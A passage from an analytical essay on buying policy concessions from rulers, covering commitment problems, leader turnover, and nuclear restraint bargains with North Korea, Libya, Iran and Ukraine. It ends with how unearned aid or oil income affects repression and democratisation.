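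Growth is also different from compliance. A secure ruler could invest aid sensibly and still break an environmental agreement. LSE's *Foreign aid encourages trade liberalization when given to politically insecure leaders* (2015), a blog article summarising a paper in a political science journal, reports that aid persuaded insecure leaders to open their countries to trade, even though the argument assumes that they use aid to prop up their rule rather than to reduce poverty. The article accepts Wright's finding and suggests that donors should choose between secure and insecure leaders according to whether they want their money spent well or want to influence other policies.

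The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats the ruler's chance of staying in office as fixed. Suppose being in office is worth 1 billion dollars a year to him, and the donor's payments raise his chance of staying there each year from 80% to 95%. His future years in office are then worth about 9.3 billion dollars with the payments and 3.2 billion without them. With q at 0.5, he would lose an expected 3 billion dollars' worth of time in office by cheating, three times what he would gain. He would comply even if the payments were worth nothing to him beyond helping him stay in office.

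An insecure ruler may therefore be worth paying for a reform that he can complete quickly, or for any policy if the payments keep him in power. If he is likely to fall whatever the donor does, he has little reason to keep a promise that won't be rewarded for many years.

### When the ruler changes

A donor that catches a ruler cheating can punish his whole country or only him. McGillivray and Smith examined punishing only the ruler in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), and developed the idea in a later book, *Punishing the Prince* (2008). In their model, two governments choose how much to cooperate, but neither can perfectly observe what the other has done. If one leader appears to cheat, the other government refuses to cooperate until he leaves office, and is then willing to cooperate with his successor.

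This gives people in the cheating leader's country a reason to replace him. They can restore cooperation by removing him, and they will if losing it would hurt them more than replacing him would. An elected leader who gets caught could therefore lose his job as well as the payments.

The loyalty effect makes a small-coalition ruler less likely to be removed, especially if his selectorate is large. His concession is therefore cheaper to buy, but he can also break his promise more safely. The effect can also prolong the punishment, because a ruler whom nobody dares to remove might keep his country cut off for decades.

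The penalty ends when the ruler falls, so it hardly deters a ruler who expects to fall soon. But unlike punishing the country permanently, it lets the donor make a new agreement with the next ruler.

Trade data suggest that foreign relations depend more on the individual ruler in autocracies than in democracies. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) compared trade between pairs of countries before and after a change of leader. Trade stayed relatively constant when the country changing leaders had a large winning coalition, but declined when it had a small one. Trade also depends on private companies' decisions, so the decline does not prove that new autocrats break their predecessors' agreements.

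*A certain gamble* (2023) argues that long-running rivalries between states should end only when a rival's governing institutions change, not merely when a new leader adopts more conciliatory policies. On this view, a donor should be careful about giving a clean slate to a successor who rules through the same institutions as the leader who cheated.

Whether an agreement survives a change of ruler can also depend on who supports the new one. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, collected data on new leaders whose support came from different groups than their predecessors' had, and examined whether military alliances survived. These changes made non-democracies more likely to end an alliance early, but had little effect in democracies. An officer who takes over from another member of the same junta may have reason to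 keep a paid bargain, because the money still goes to his supporters. A rival whose supporters never received any of it would have less to lose by breaking the agreement, unless the donor began paying them too.

Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that democracies are more consistent because the way they choose leaders and make policy limits a new leader's incentive and opportunity to change course. For a democracy, the chance that the leader stays in office is therefore the wrong number for the formula. A prime minister may have only an even chance of winning the next election, but the agreement she signed could be very likely to survive if she loses.

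### When the donor does not pay

The donor can cheat too. Once the ruler has complied for a year, it could keep the money, although it would then lose the concession in later years. Suppose the concession is worth b dollars a year to the donor, and the donor also gives next year a weight of d. The ruler is certain to notice a missing payment, so the donor pays if:

d × (b − p) / (1 − d) ≥ p

This simplifies to p ≤ d × b. If the concession is worth 900 million dollars a year and d is 0.9025, the donor will pay up to 812 million, far more than the 216 million the ruler needs. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new government will abandon the deal, d falls to 0.722 for both sides. The ruler now needs 770 million, but the donor can be trusted to pay only up to 650 million, so the bargain fails even though the concession is still worth more to the donor than the ruler's price.

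Donors and recipients both break their promises. Swedlund (2017), in *Foreign aid's commitment problem*, describes more than 150 interviews with senior officials in Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda and Tanzania, and a survey of the heads of major aid agencies' offices in 20 African countries. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, promised donors for years to stop creating new districts, but kept creating them when it suited him politically. After the 2008 financial crisis, parliaments in donor countries cut aid budgets so deeply that many agencies had to withdraw money they had already promised.

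Swedlund argues that governments try new forms of aid partly to solve this problem, including general budget support, a fungible payment that goes straight into the recipient's treasury. According to figures from AidData, a research group that tracks aid, budget support rose from 11.5 billion dollars in 1990 to nearly 100 billion in 2002, but had fallen to about 10 billion by 2013. Recipients will make larger concessions for money they can count on, but budget support did not stop either side from breaking its promises, and donors lost interest in it.

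Rich democracies have also broken promises to each other about aid. In 2001 members of the OECD's committee of aid donors agreed to stop requiring the poorest countries to spend aid on the donor's own goods and services, a practice known as tying. Carcelli (2021), in *Reconsidering Bureaucratic Capacity and Treaty Compliance*, found that the tied share fell from nearly 13% in 2001 to 5% in 2004, but reached 16% by 2010. The main development agencies, whose heads had attended the meeting, largely kept the promise. Other parts of government, such as agriculture and labour departments, tied more of their aid and gained a larger share of the budget. The agreement was voluntary and had no enforcement, so it is a poor guide to binding contracts. But it suggests that a recipient should find out whether the officials who promise the money will control it later.

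Some evidence is more favourable to donors. *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements* (Odedokun 2003) found that 22 donors paid out a growing share of the aid they had pledged between 1970 and 2000. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) argues that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people think, despite the sharp contrasts between recent American presidents. Both predate 2025, when the US government closed USAID, its main aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes. A ruler considering a long-term American offer today has reason to think payment is less likely than the earlier record suggests.

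A donor's unreliability may also affect which rulers accept its offers. *Commitment Problems and the Audience Costs of Free Aid* (O'Brien-Udry, 2019) models an elected leader whose donor withdraws from a project. Voters cannot tell whether the project was worthwhile, but they can see whether the leader finishes it. She may therefore finish a useless project at public expense to keep her job. If another term is worth 5 million dollars to her and finishing the project costs 3 million, she will finish it. An autocrat's small group of supporters probably knows whether the project is useful, so he can drop a useless one without losing their support.

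Kosovo is O'Brien-Udry's example of a democracy that depended on a donor's promise. The World Bank backed plans for a new coal power plant there for more than a decade, and ministers repeatedly cited its support to defend the project. In 2017 the government signed a contract that required a public company to buy the plant's electricity for more than the market price. The Bank withdrew its support in October 2018.

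In the model, elected leaders avoid unreliable donors because a donor's broken promise can hurt them at the next election. Autocrats can take that risk. But a ruler who doubts that the money will keep coming has less reason to comply, so an unreliable donor may sign up autocrats easily but struggle to get them to keep their promises.

O'Brien-Udry compared promised and actual payments in about 822,000 records of aid projects from 1947 to 2013. For aid from individual governments, payments fell further short of promises when the recipient was more autocratic. For aid from international organisations such as the World Bank, the direction of the relationship depended on which projects the analysis included. Autocracies also tended to deal with donors whose payments fell further short on average, as the model predicts. However, nearly three-quarters of the projects had no recorded commitment,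 and a shortfall can mean that the recipient broke the conditions and the donor rightly withheld the money. The data therefore cannot show how often each side cheats the other.

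## What happened when nuclear restraint was bought?

A government that could build nuclear weapons can ask its rivals to pay it not to. This bargain has the same commitment problem as other long-term deals, but the ruler risks more because a weapons programme may also protect him from attack. The United States and its partners made such deals with North Korea, Libya, Iran and Ukraine. All four eventually turned out badly for at least one side, but the government being paid was not always the one that broke the deal.

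### Why a state would sell its weapons programme

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of William Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), models two states that bargain year after year. One of them can pay to develop nuclear weapons, which would let it demand more in later years. If its rival credibly threatens war to stop it, the state does not build and gets nothing for holding back. It also does not build if the weapons would cost more than they are worth to it. Between these extremes, the rival offers concessions immediately and the state accepts.

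An example with invented figures shows where the price comes from. Suppose a bomb would let a ruler extract an extra 1 billion dollars a year from his rival, starting next year, and would cost him 4 billion to build. If he values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the extra income is worth 9 billion now, so building leaves him 5 billion better off. A payment of p a year from next year onward is worth 9p. He therefore accepts anything above about 556 million a year, or in general:

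p ≥ B − K(1 − d)/d

B is the bomb's yearly benefit to the ruler, K is the cost of building it, and d is the weight he puts on a dollar received next year. At that price, the rival pays 444 million a year less than it would lose to a nuclear-armed neighbour, and the saving comes entirely from the 4 billion not spent on weapons.

The rival also has a reason to keep paying. If it skipped a payment, it would save 556 million dollars, but the ruler would start building and cost the rival an extra 444 million a year from then on, a loss worth 4 billion today. In this model, the ruler's ability to go back to building protects his income.

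*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that a ruler can benefit if the bomb is expensive. If building it cost only 500 million, he would demand at least 944 million a year. His rival would then save just 56 million by paying him, and might prefer to attack.

The rival may not know how much the bomb would cost the ruler. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 4 billion or 500 million. Offering 944 million a year would stop the ruler in either case. Offering 556 million would cost the rival an average of 778 million, because the ruler would accept half the time and build the bomb half the time. The rival does better with the low offer, even though it leaves a 50% chance of a bomb. In Spaniel's model, too, the best offer can leave some risk that the state will build, according to *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Stanford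 FSI's announcement of his talk.

### How a deal can come apart

A ruler who disarms too thoroughly loses this protection. Suppose he ships his equipment abroad and would have to spend 12 billion dollars to start again. If the bomb is worth only 9 billion dollars to him, he would not rebuild even if the payments stopped, so his rival no longer needs to pay. If he keeps his factories under seal instead, he can respond to a missed payment, but he can also cheat more quickly.

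A shift in military power can prevent a deal. In *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2019), the rival cannot credibly threaten to attack today but will be able to later. The ruler expects the payments to end once the threat is credible, so he has to build now or lose his chance. In the example, if that moment were a year away, the rival would have to pay 5 billion dollars immediately to match what the ruler gains from building, and he could take the money and build anyway. Spaniel uses this to explain why the Soviet Union built the bomb it tested in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to start another war, but Soviet leaders could not count on that lasting.

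How much a state must be offered also depends on how far its programme has got. Bas and Coe, two political scientists, find that states are most likely to make deals when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate war enforces it, while an early deal needs only the threat of sanctions. A government that expects a generous offer later will therefore refuse an early one. In the doctoral dissertation *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe places the best moment to bargain earlier, when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

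Bas and Coe also conclude that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one, whereas in Spaniel's model a credible threat of war makes payment unnecessary. The conclusions probably differ because the models make different assumptions about what the rival can see. In a companion model by Bas and Coe, the rival observes the programme imperfectly and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. A ruler might hope to finish before the rival notices, so the threat alone does not always stop him.

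Threats create another difficulty for a payer. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count. He argues that a target gives in only if it expects to escape punishment by doing so, and that a government weakens this expectation when it takes steps to make its threat believable. The target may also worry that the government has other demands, that a different enemy will attack anyway, or that confessing will invite new accusations. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that sanctions deter only if restraint reliably brings relief.

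These arguments treat each state as a single actor and leave out the winning coalition. In selectorate theory, giving up a weapons programme differs from casting a vote at the United Nations because much of the loss falls on the ruler and his generals. Like the earlier example of a policy that hurts the ruler's own supporters, this concession can be expensive to buy even when the coalition is small.

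### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In the early 1990s, American intelligence believed that North Korea had extracted enough plutonium from its reactor at Yongbyon for one or two bombs. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, North Korea froze that reactor, two larger ones under construction and the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. It would dismantle them only after receiving two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons material.

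The United States agreed to arrange the new reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Until they were running, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also reduce barriers to trade and move towards full diplomatic relations. An international consortium estimated that the reactors would cost 4.6 billion dollars, with most of the money to come from South Korea and Japan. The United States contributed roughly 400 million dollars to the consortium, mainly for oil.

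Kim Jong Il, who ruled North Korea from 1994, could not easily share payment in this form among his generals. Heavy fuel oil is too thick for cars and tanks, and the agreement specified that it was for heating and electricity. The oil still saved the government money that could be spent elsewhere. Some of the early deliveries reportedly went to a steel mill.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the frozen plants for eight years. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete. The freeze also gave inspectors no access to other sites, where North Korea began acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb.

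American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002 and said its diplomats had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003 and tested its first weapon in October 2006.

North Korea appears to have cheated while the oil was still arriving. The Agreed Framework did not mention uranium enrichment, but it committed North Korea to an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. North Korea blamed the United States. Builders did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, the oil had often come late, and the United States had kept most sanctions until 2000. In January 2002, President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil".

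Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, blamed American neglect. He said the United States had successfully negotiated two weapons agreements with North Korea but let them lapse, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. His criticism and the charge of cheating can both be right. The freeze had a lasting effect, because North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which would have produced far more plutonium than the one it had.

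A second bargain lasted only weeks. On 29 February 2012, two months after Kim Jong Un succeeded his father, the United States and North Korea announced that North Korea would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and let inspectors return. The United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food aid, mostly for young children and pregnant women. It chose foods such as a corn and soya blend partly because soldiers and officials were less likely to want them than rice.

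In March, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. The United States suspended the aid, and the rocket failed in April. American officials said they had warned that a satellite launch would break the deal, because the rocket uses the same technology as a missile. North Korea said it had never agreed to give up satellites. The two governments had issued separate statements instead of signing one text, which made this dispute possible.

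Mint's *How Kim Jong Un gets away with building nukes and ghosting Trump* puts North Korea's arsenal at about 60 warheads, up from 20 to 30 in 2019. Before President Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026, American officials discussed a more modest bargain: a formal end to the Korean War and a statement that would not call for disarmament, in return for limits on nuclear and missile tests. Trump and Kim did not meet. Jang's *Trump denies Kim snub as he signals openess to talks* reports that Trump denied Kim had snubbed him and said denuclearisation would remain a central topic. On 26 November, North Korean state media reported that Kim had toured two plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026).

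### Libya gives up everything

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The bargain followed nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and components, including centrifuge parts, to Tennessee. In March a ship took away more than 1,000 tonnes of other equipment. Inspectors could therefore check compliance largely by watching the equipment leave. The Arms Control Association's *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* attributes much of the confidence in Libya's disarmament to this sort of voluntary openness.

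The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya received no large cash payment, but oil companies returned and signed contracts with the state, which gave its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, income and business opportunities to share with relatives and allies. Meanwhile, Libya was paying up to 2.7 billion dollars to the families of people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, in instalments that depended on the lifting of sanctions.

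Gaddafi's reasons remain disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, asked whether he feared being the next target after Iraq, or whether the war there had tied the United States down and forced it to negotiate. Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons as early as 1999, which suggests that it wanted relief from sanctions before the invasion of Iraq. He also had less to give up than the announcement implied. Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* describes the nuclear programme as already failing.

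In November 2009 Libya delayed a shipment of its last highly enriched uranium for about a month and complained that the promised benefits had been slow to arrive. It had little else left to withhold. This fits the earlier argument that a ruler who has disarmed completely has no way to make the other side deliver the rest of what it promised.

The nuclear part of the deal outlasted Gaddafi. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised NATO countries to protect civilians during an uprising, and they began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him in October. The new government then declared chemical shells that he had hidden from inspectors in breach of the deal.

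Whether the Western governments broke their commitments to Gaddafi depends on what they had offered him. The text of the 2003 agreement has never been made public, according to remarks by the security researcher Jim Walsh republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016). No public evidence shows that anyone promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. Still, he could reasonably have expected that the governments he had made peace with would not help to overthrow him.

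### Sanctions relief for Iran

Iran's 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a late deal in Bas and Coe's sense. American officials estimated that Iran was two or three months from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. It agreed to the following limits:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms, for 15 years.
- It would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and enrich with only 5,060 of them, for ten years.
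- It would remove the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium, and fill it with concrete.

IAEA inspectors could monitor Iran's enrichment plants continuously, watch centrifuge production for 20 years and request access to undeclared sites. Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Because of these changes, Iran would have needed about a year to make the material for a bomb, longer than before.

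Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could freely use about $50 billion of its own money that sanctions had frozen abroad, while Iran's central bank put the figure at $32 billion. Oil exports roughly doubled. The payment was highly fungible, because Iran's rulers could spend the money on hospitals, allied militias abroad, or the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime. The agreement did not require them to account for it.

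For more than two years, the IAEA's quarterly reports showed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. It briefly exceeded a limit on heavy water, a reactor material, by small amounts. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran waited about a year before it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, while a bomb usually requires about 90%.

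On this chronology, the United States broke the deal first. Trump's supporters reply that the agreement was not a binding treaty, that its main limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or militias. They also point to documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, which showed that Iran had hidden details of its earlier weapons work. The documents were evidence that Iran had been dishonest before the deal, but not that it had exceeded its limits on enrichment.

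Iran cited a paragraph in which it had reserved the right to stop complying if sanctions returned. The demands about missiles and militias illustrate Pauly's first reason for doubting assurances, because a government that had met the nuclear terms still faced punishment over other issues.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions in September. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the IAEA has not known since the June attacks what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 began another war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the nuclear sites were attacked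 again in this war, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* mentions no major strikes on them since June 2025.

A new bargain seemed possible in June 2026, when the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war and the IAEA prepared to return, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran immediately denied making any new commitment on inspections, as state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). Its security chief has also ruled out sending enriched uranium abroad as part of a deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

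By late November, talks were deadlocked. At an IAEA meeting, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections would require an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The next day, the United States and three European governments demanded that inspectors return without delay. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant since February.

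### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine had physical custody of them, but officers in Moscow held the launch codes, and building a working arsenal of its own would have taken Ukraine years and a great deal of money. Ukraine was a democracy with a much larger winning coalition than the other three countries. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, Spaniel treats Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as cases of this type of bargaining.

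In a statement signed with the United States and Russia in January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to compensate for the uranium in the weapons, and the United States would advance Russia 60 million dollars to start the exchange. American aid for 1994 and 1995 came to about 700 million dollars, half of it for dismantling weapons. Reactor fuel provides electricity for everyone, and Ukraine's leader could not easily have shared it among a few allies. Selectorate theory expects a leader with a large coalition to want this sort of compensation.

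Ukraine also wanted security. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its independence and borders and not to use force against it except in self-defence, but they did not promise to defend it.

President Leonid Kravchuk, who negotiated the exchange, lost an election in July 1994. His successor, Leonid Kuchma, kept the agreement, and in November parliament voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT. The last warhead left Ukraine on 1 June 1996. This supports the earlier argument that a commitment can survive a change of leader in a democracy.

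Russia broke the memorandum in 2014, when it seized Crimea, and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. President Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had no obligations. His foreign minister said that Russia's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text contradicts both, because it covers borders and conventional force and has no provision for a change of government. Many Ukrainians think that the United States and Britain failed them too, although both could answer that they had promised no military help.

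### Comparing the four bargains

| | North Korea, 1994 | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2015 | Ukraine, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given up | Plutonium production, frozen on site | Entire nuclear programme, chemical weapons, longer-range missiles | Most of its enriched uranium and centrifuges, for a limited time | About 1,900 warheads |
| Received | Fuel oil and two unfinished reactors | Sanctions relief and diplomatic relations | Sanctions relief, including tens of billions of dollars in frozen funds | Reactor fuel, aid and security assurances |
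| Could the ruler pass it to supporters? | With difficulty | Easily, through oil income and contracts | Easily | Only to a limited extent |
| Checks on compliance | Inspectors at the frozen sites | Removal of equipment and inspections | Continuous monitoring and inspections | Shipment of warheads to Russia |
| How long it held | 8 years | The nuclear part never failed | Just over 2 years on both sides | Ukraine has kept its side; Russia did so until 2014 |
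| Who broke it first | Disputed: secret enrichment by North Korea, late delivery by its partners | Gaddafi hid chemical weapons; NATO attacked in 2011 | The United States | Russia |

Some small-coalition rulers took the payment and did not cheat. Iran kept the main limits until the United States left the deal, and Libya gave up its whole nuclear programme. Rulers were no more likely to cheat when they could spend the payment freely, since the clearest secret violation was in North Korea, where the payment was hardest to divert.

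Inspections seem to have mattered more. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, concludes from the records of Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea that no one can be sure of restraint without intrusive verification. North Korea's record supports this, because it cheated in places inspectors were not watching. Iran's record shows that good verification does not guarantee that the payer will stay in the deal.

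Prices do not follow coalition size in any obvious way. North Korea's partners planned to spend more than 4.6 billion dollars to freeze a small programme, far more than the value of the fuel and aid Ukraine received for giving up a huge arsenal. But Ukraine could not easily use its warheads, and it wanted good relations with the West for many other reasons. Bas and Coe's theory fits the autocracies somewhat better. Iran, which was close to a bomb, received a much more valuable offer than Libya, which was not.

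Four cases cannot separate these explanations. Only one of the countries had a large coalition, and it differed from the others in almost every other respect. Threats accompanied the payments in all three autocracies, so nobody can tell how much restraint the money alone would have bought.

These cases are also famous, and deals become famous when they fail. *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (Spaniel 2019) calculates that more than five times as many states could have built nuclear weapons as did, and argues that agreements explain the difference. Some of the states that held back may not have wanted a bomb. But if even a few accepted a little-known deal, a list of famous failures makes payment look less effective than it is.

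### Did Gaddafi's fall teach other rulers not to sell?

A ruler who gives up his weapons may reduce his chance of staying in power, and money compensates poorly for that. In the earlier example, a ruler valued being in office at 1 billion dollars a year and had a 95% chance of surviving each year, so his expected future years in office were worth about 9.3 billion to him. If disarming cuts his yearly chance of survival to 92%, they are worth 6.9 billion, and he would need an extra 334 million a year to make up the loss. If he expected to be overthrown and killed, as Gaddafi was, almost no payment would be enough.

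Other governments drew attention to Gaddafi's fate. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to leave the country defenceless before an invasion. Khamenei said that Gaddafi had packed his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handed it to the West. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials reacted angrily. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that Gaddafi's overthrow makes even a good offer look suspect. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, goes further, claiming that the present system rewards states that acquire nuclear weapons and endangers those that do not.

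The timing does not fit a simple lesson from Libya. North Korea had abandoned the Agreed Framework and tested two weapons before 2011. Kim Jong Un made the food deal four months after Gaddafi died, and in 2019 he offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for relief from most UN sanctions. Iran signed its agreement in 2015. A government that wants a bomb anyway also has reason to cite Libya, because doing so makes its decision sound defensive. Gaddafi's failing programme might not have produced a weapon by 2011 even if he had kept it.

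Gaddafi's fall may have changed the terms that rulers demand more than their willingness to bargain. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept thousands of centrifuges, which allowed it to respond when the United States reimposed sanctions. But Iran had insisted on enriching uranium for years before Gaddafi fell, so his fall cannot fully explain why it kept the centrifuges.

Iran's experience is now a stronger warning to other rulers than Libya's. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, kept to the main ones until the United States withdrew from the deal, and was attacked in 2025 and 2026 while it still had no bomb. North Korea broke its agreements, built an arsenal and has not been attacked. Iran now demands guarantees against attack and Kim demands that Washington accept his weapons, both seeking protection that money cannot provide.

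## What does paying an autocrat cost beyond the money?

Paying a ruler to change one policy can do harm even if both sides keep the bargain. The money can help him silence his own citizens, and other rulers can learn from the deal that threats bring in money. The payment can also prompt a rival government to offer him more.

### How unearned income helps a ruler survive

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's models, aid deals leave the recipient's citizens worse off, partly because outside money lets a ruler restrict the press and public meetings even though this reduces his tax revenue. Their 2008 article on revolutionary threats examines when a ruler would choose to impose such restrictions.

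Citizens in the model do not rebel as long as

r × G ≤ k

Here r is the chance that a revolt succeeds, G is each citizen's gain if it does, and k is the loss from taking part. r rises with the supply of public goods.

Suppose each citizen would lose 10 by joining a revolt and gain 100 if it succeeded. With a 20% chance of success, the expected gain is 20, so they rebel. The ruler could close newspapers and ban meetings until the chance falls to 8%, which cuts the expected gain to 8. Or he could provide so many public goods that victory would bring only 40 more than people already have. Even if those goods raised the chance of success to 22%, the expected gain would be 8.8.

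A ruler's choice between repression and extra public goods depends on where his money comes from. Suppose repression would cost him 30% of his tax revenue and the extra public goods would cost 200 million dollars. If he raises 1 billion dollars in taxes, repression would cost him 300 million, so he provides the public goods. If half of that billion came from oil or aid instead, repression would cost him only 150 million, and he would choose it.

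Revolt and repression also depend on the size of the ruler's coalition. In the article's numerical example, citizens threaten to revolt only if the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. They have too few freedoms to organise if it is smaller, and are fairly satisfied if it is larger. Within that range, the ruler prefers repression if his coalition has fewer than about 494 members.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the argument on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They built an index of "core public goods" from civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes (as a sign that people could assemble) and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They counted a government as threatened if demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had, on balance, increased over five years.

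Among threatened governments with the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a drop in core public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. Among those with the largest coalitions, there was no significant difference. Small coalitions also tended to shrink further with oil income. Aid seemed to have a similar effect, but the estimate was significant only when a democracy score replaced the study's own index of coalition size. Where the coalition was already fairly large, aid to a threatened government was associated with more democracy.

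These results are harder to interpret because the test counts general strikes both as a sign of freedom and as a sign of revolutionary threat, so the two measures partly overlap.

In a later article, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked directly at how long leaders last. They found that extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cut a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by about half. The same amount of oil income cut it by about 20%. When they included oil and aid in the same analysis, neither had a significant effect.

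### Why aid may differ from oil

The abstract of that article still lists foreign aid among the resources that help leaders survive. Bermeo (2016), in *Aid is Not Oil*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The estimated effect of aid on a small-coalition leader's survival had a p-value of 0.87, so if aid had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large 87% of the time.

Bermeo argues that aid differs from oil because a donor can choose what form it takes. Even aid for a particular programme can be fungible, because the ruler might have paid for that programme anyway. If a donor buys vaccines that the government was about to buy, every dose may reach a child, but the government keeps the money it would have spent. Aid is non-fungible if it pays for something the government would not have funded.

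In Bermeo's model, a democratic donor buys a concession from an autocrat and would prefer not to entrench him. The autocrat prefers fungible money, so non-fungible aid costs more. Suppose he would accept either 2 million dollars in fungible aid or 3 million in non-fungible aid, and the donor regards each fungible dollar as doing political harm worth h dollars. The donor chooses the non-fungible aid if

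3 < 2(1 + h)

A donor will choose non-fungible aid over cash if h, which measures how much it cares about democracy, is more than 0.5. A donor that cares less than this will give cash. So will a donor that needs a very large favour, because non-fungible aid loses its appeal to the ruler faster than cash does as the amount grows.

Bermeo therefore expected aid to hinder democracy less after the Cold War, when most developing countries mattered less strategically and donors cared more about democracy. Bermeo expected no such change for oil income. The test used data on 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010 to identify years in which a country's democracy score rose by at least three points on a 21-point scale. Such rises occurred in 4 to 5% of observations both during and after the Cold War. Bermeo left out aid from authoritarian donors.

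The coefficients imply roughly the following changes in the odds of such a rise when income from each source doubles:

| Income per person | Cold War | After the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | 15% lower | 13% higher, not significant |
| Oil | 5% lower, not significant | 9% lower |

The change in aid's effect between the two periods is statistically significant, but the change in oil's effect is not. The pattern for aid also appears when Bermeo compares each country only with itself over time. The same shift appears in data from an earlier study by Kevin Morrison, who had grouped aid with oil as non-tax revenue.

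The exception matters to anyone buying a valuable concession. Among the five countries that received the most American military aid each year, more economic aid was still associated with a lower chance of democratic change after the Cold War. The size of that estimate is unreliable because it rests on at most 90 observations, which would include only about four democratic changes at the average rate. But the result fits the model's prediction that a ruler with something important to sell can insist on money he controls.

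Bermeo did not directly measure how much aid rulers could redirect, and the results would look similar if donors had simply pressed harder for elections after 1991. *Aid Is Not Oil* also says its findings do not show that aid causes democratisation. They do undermine the claim that aid inevitably props up autocrats, which already had weaker evidence behind it than the same claim about oil. But a donor who wants to avoid the harm may have to pay more, as in the example, where the safer form of aid costs 50% more.

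### Paying a ruler to stop a danger

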